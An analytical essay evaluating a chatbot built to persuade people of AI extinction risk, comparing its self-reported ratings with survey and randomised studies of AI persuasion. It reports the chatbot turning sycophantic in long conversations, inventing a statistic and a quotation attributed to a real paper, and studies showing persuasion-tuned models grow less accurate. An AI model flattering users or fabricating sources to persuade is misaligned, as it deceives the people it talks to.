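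Samin judges that about a third of his chatbot's replies are "basically perfect". He is fairly candid in implying that the other two thirds aren't, but he is grading his own work, and he is grading the arguments rather than whether they change anyone's mind.

### The ratings

After a reply, users can rate how helpful it was from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, Samin reported 24 ratings, with an average of 4.46 and a median of 5. On its home page, *AI could end humanity*, the AI Safety and Governance Fund repeats the average and median, omits the number of ratings, and concludes that users on average "moved nearly halfway toward having their minds completely changed".

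The ratings don't support this conclusion. The bottom of the scale is about helpfulness and the top is about changing one's mind, so a 5 could easily come from someone who found the reply fairly useful without changing their mind. Samin's own comments also show that the scale works badly, because people who already agreed with the chatbot gave both low and high ratings. He thought most of the zeros came from effective altruists and people who were already convinced. But a couple of AI safety researchers gave positive ratings, which he found suspicious because they presumably hadn't changed their minds either.

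The Fund also doesn't ask users what they believed beforehand and has no comparison group. Only some users leave a rating, and Samin said this selection worried him most. When a commenter, OscarD, pointed out that a rating of 10 doesn't prove that anyone was persuaded or will act differently, Samin agreed. He remained optimistic because of the wording at the top of the scale and what people wrote in the comment box.

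Twenty-four ratings are very few, even for measuring helpfulness. If their standard deviation was 3.5, which is plausible when many people choose the ends of a scale, the true average could be anywhere from about 3 to 6.

The ratings from people who arrived through advertisements matter most, because they are the strangers the Fund pays to reach. AIGSI and AISGF call these ratings more representative. In the comments on his announcement, Samin said that their median was also 5 and their average "noticeably higher", but he gave neither the average nor the number of people. He also said that the average for all users had fallen after he posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already know the arguments. The 4.46 on the home page matches the average before that fall, so it is probably out of date.

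### Asking before and after

The reader who suggested a survey to Samin was almost certainly Otto Barten, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Otto. He founded the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about existential risk. The research he mentioned is probably *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, a study by the Observatory's Alexia Georgiadis that Otto (2023) describes in *Paper Summary*.

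Georgiadis asked ten groups of 50 people the before-and-after question, showing each group a different article or video about AI risk. The share of people who added AI to their list of likely causes of extinction or moved it up ranged from 26% to 64% across the groups and averaged 40%. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

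This method is much better than the Fund's ratings because it measures a belief twice, but without a control group it exaggerates success. Someone who answers carelessly might leave AI off the first list and include it on the second, and Georgiadis would count that person as persuaded. An equally careless change in the other direction would count as no effect, so the errors don't cancel out. Such errors are also likely to be common. Otto admits in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that some participants in the Observatory's surveys don't take every question seriously, and that some of their answers contradict each other.

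Barten mentioned 300 participants to Samin, which matches these later surveys of public awareness. In the most recent one, 24% of Americans named AI or something similar as a likely cause of extinction, up from 7% in December 2022. A good explanation could move the remaining three quarters or so, so the question would suit the Fund's purpose. Samin said that the Fund would experiment with better questions, but it doesn't appear to have run the survey.

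A more recent survey shows how much difference a baseline makes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk Soares gave at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote and the Fund gives away. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, was around 70% after the talk, but it was already around 50% before. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose by only 6 points, and 61% didn't change their answer.

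Most of the people who changed their estimates were newcomers. Those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. If the chatbot works similarly, its effect depends heavily on who uses it, and forum readers are a poor group to test it on. Kestin and Soares had no control group either, and their audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title.

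### What randomised experiments show

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, used the kind of design that the Fund lacks. They recruited American adults who believed a conspiracy theory, asked them to explain why, and had them rate their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100. In the second of two experiments, with 903 participants, some then talked with a chatbot that argued against the theory. A control group talked with the same kind of AI about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Everyone then rated the theory again.

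Belief fell by 14.6 points among those who argued with the chatbot, and by 1.4 points in the control group. The difference was 0.88 standard deviations, which is very large for a single conversation. Among people who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% of those who argued with the chatbot ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

So a chatbot can change minds even on subjects where people are known to be stubborn, but Samin's chatbot may not have an effect this large. Costello and colleagues argued against popular theories that often have plenty of evidence against them, whereas the Fund wants people to accept a forecast on which experts disagree. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5%. Costello's participants were also paid to finish the conversation, while someone who clicks on an advertisement can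 leave after one paragraph.

Political opinions may be a closer comparison. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Under typical conditions, a conversation moved opinion by about 9 points on a 100-point scale relative to a control group. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

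The two studies offer somewhat conflicting evidence on whether Samin was right to move from fixed messages to conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Costello and colleagues found that a single message written for the participant had about 79% of the effect of a conversation. Conversation probably helps, but a good answer to the person's first objection may produce most of the effect.

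There is less support for asking people's age and profession. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of personalising the arguments, some using demographic details, and personalisation added less than half a point on average. The Fund may still want the details for its research, but if the question drives visitors away, asking it could easily reduce the chatbot's overall persuasive effect.

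The Fund could run a similar experiment fairly cheaply. If it split Barten's 300 participants evenly between its chatbot and an irrelevant conversation, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a third of a standard deviation, far smaller than the effect Costello and colleagues found.

### The objections

Several people who tried the chatbot thought it pushed too hard to persuade them. One LessWrong reader said the website put them on guard, and recommended asking people about their beliefs before questioning those beliefs. Samin accepted that the design was poor, but thought it would be misleading to tell visitors "I care about your opinion, please share". He preferred to tell them that they were missing information that mattered to them. The AI Safety Info team member thought the chatbot explained things well but made little effort to understand the person. Samin answered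 that, once people are reading a reply, the Fund cares slightly more about what convinces them than about what they are curious about.

The experiments mostly support Samin here. Costello and colleagues told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. Neither detectably weakened the effect. But when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that a model told to supply facts and evidence was more persuasive than one told to use deep canvassing, a method built on sympathetic listening.

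Other users complained that the chatbot's answers were too long. One asked a short question and got "a wall of text", and Samin said he hadn't worked out how to make the answers short but still valid. The problem seems worth solving, because Costello and colleagues roughly halved the length of their AI's replies without any detectable loss of persuasion.

Samin also concedes that in long conversations the chatbot sometimes becomes sycophantic and agrees with whatever the user says. It can also keep arguing when there is little to gain. One reader told it that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five chambers loaded rather than six, and should stop. The chatbot kept arguing for six, even though the reader already wanted what the Fund wants.

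The most serious complaint was about accuracy. A commenter called titotal reported that the chatbot had attributed a 69% figure and a quotation to a real paper that contained neither, and had given broken links. Titotal called it a "lying propaganda bot". Samin looked up titotal's conversations and replied that the chatbot had clearly said most machine learning researchers don't expect AI to kill everyone. He said it invents plausible numbers only when people ask for them, which happens very rarely, and that the website warns about false links. A newcomer can't tell an invented quotation from a real one, and Samin himself advises campaigners to retract anything inexact, though he is right that an invented number isn't the same as a deliberate lie.

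Hackenburg and colleagues found that the changes that made their chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When they told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. But if the Fund keeps the most persuasive replies without also checking their accuracy, it may end up with more errors.

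Ian Turner, another commenter, asked whether someone could automate persuasion about the dangers of vaccines in the same way. Samin replied that the chatbot does depend on being right, because most conversations are about the arguments and its arguments are valid. He added that someone could change parts of the prompt to make it argue for anything, so he shares it only with some allied organisations. These answers are in tension, because if a modified version also persuaded people, the chatbot's success wouldn't depend on being right and would be poor evidence for its conclusion.

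A LessWrong reader suggested testing whether language models are just as good at convincing people that AI is not a big risk. Samin answered that the Fund had tried hard to make sure its chatbot used only correct and valid arguments, but he didn't take up the suggestion.
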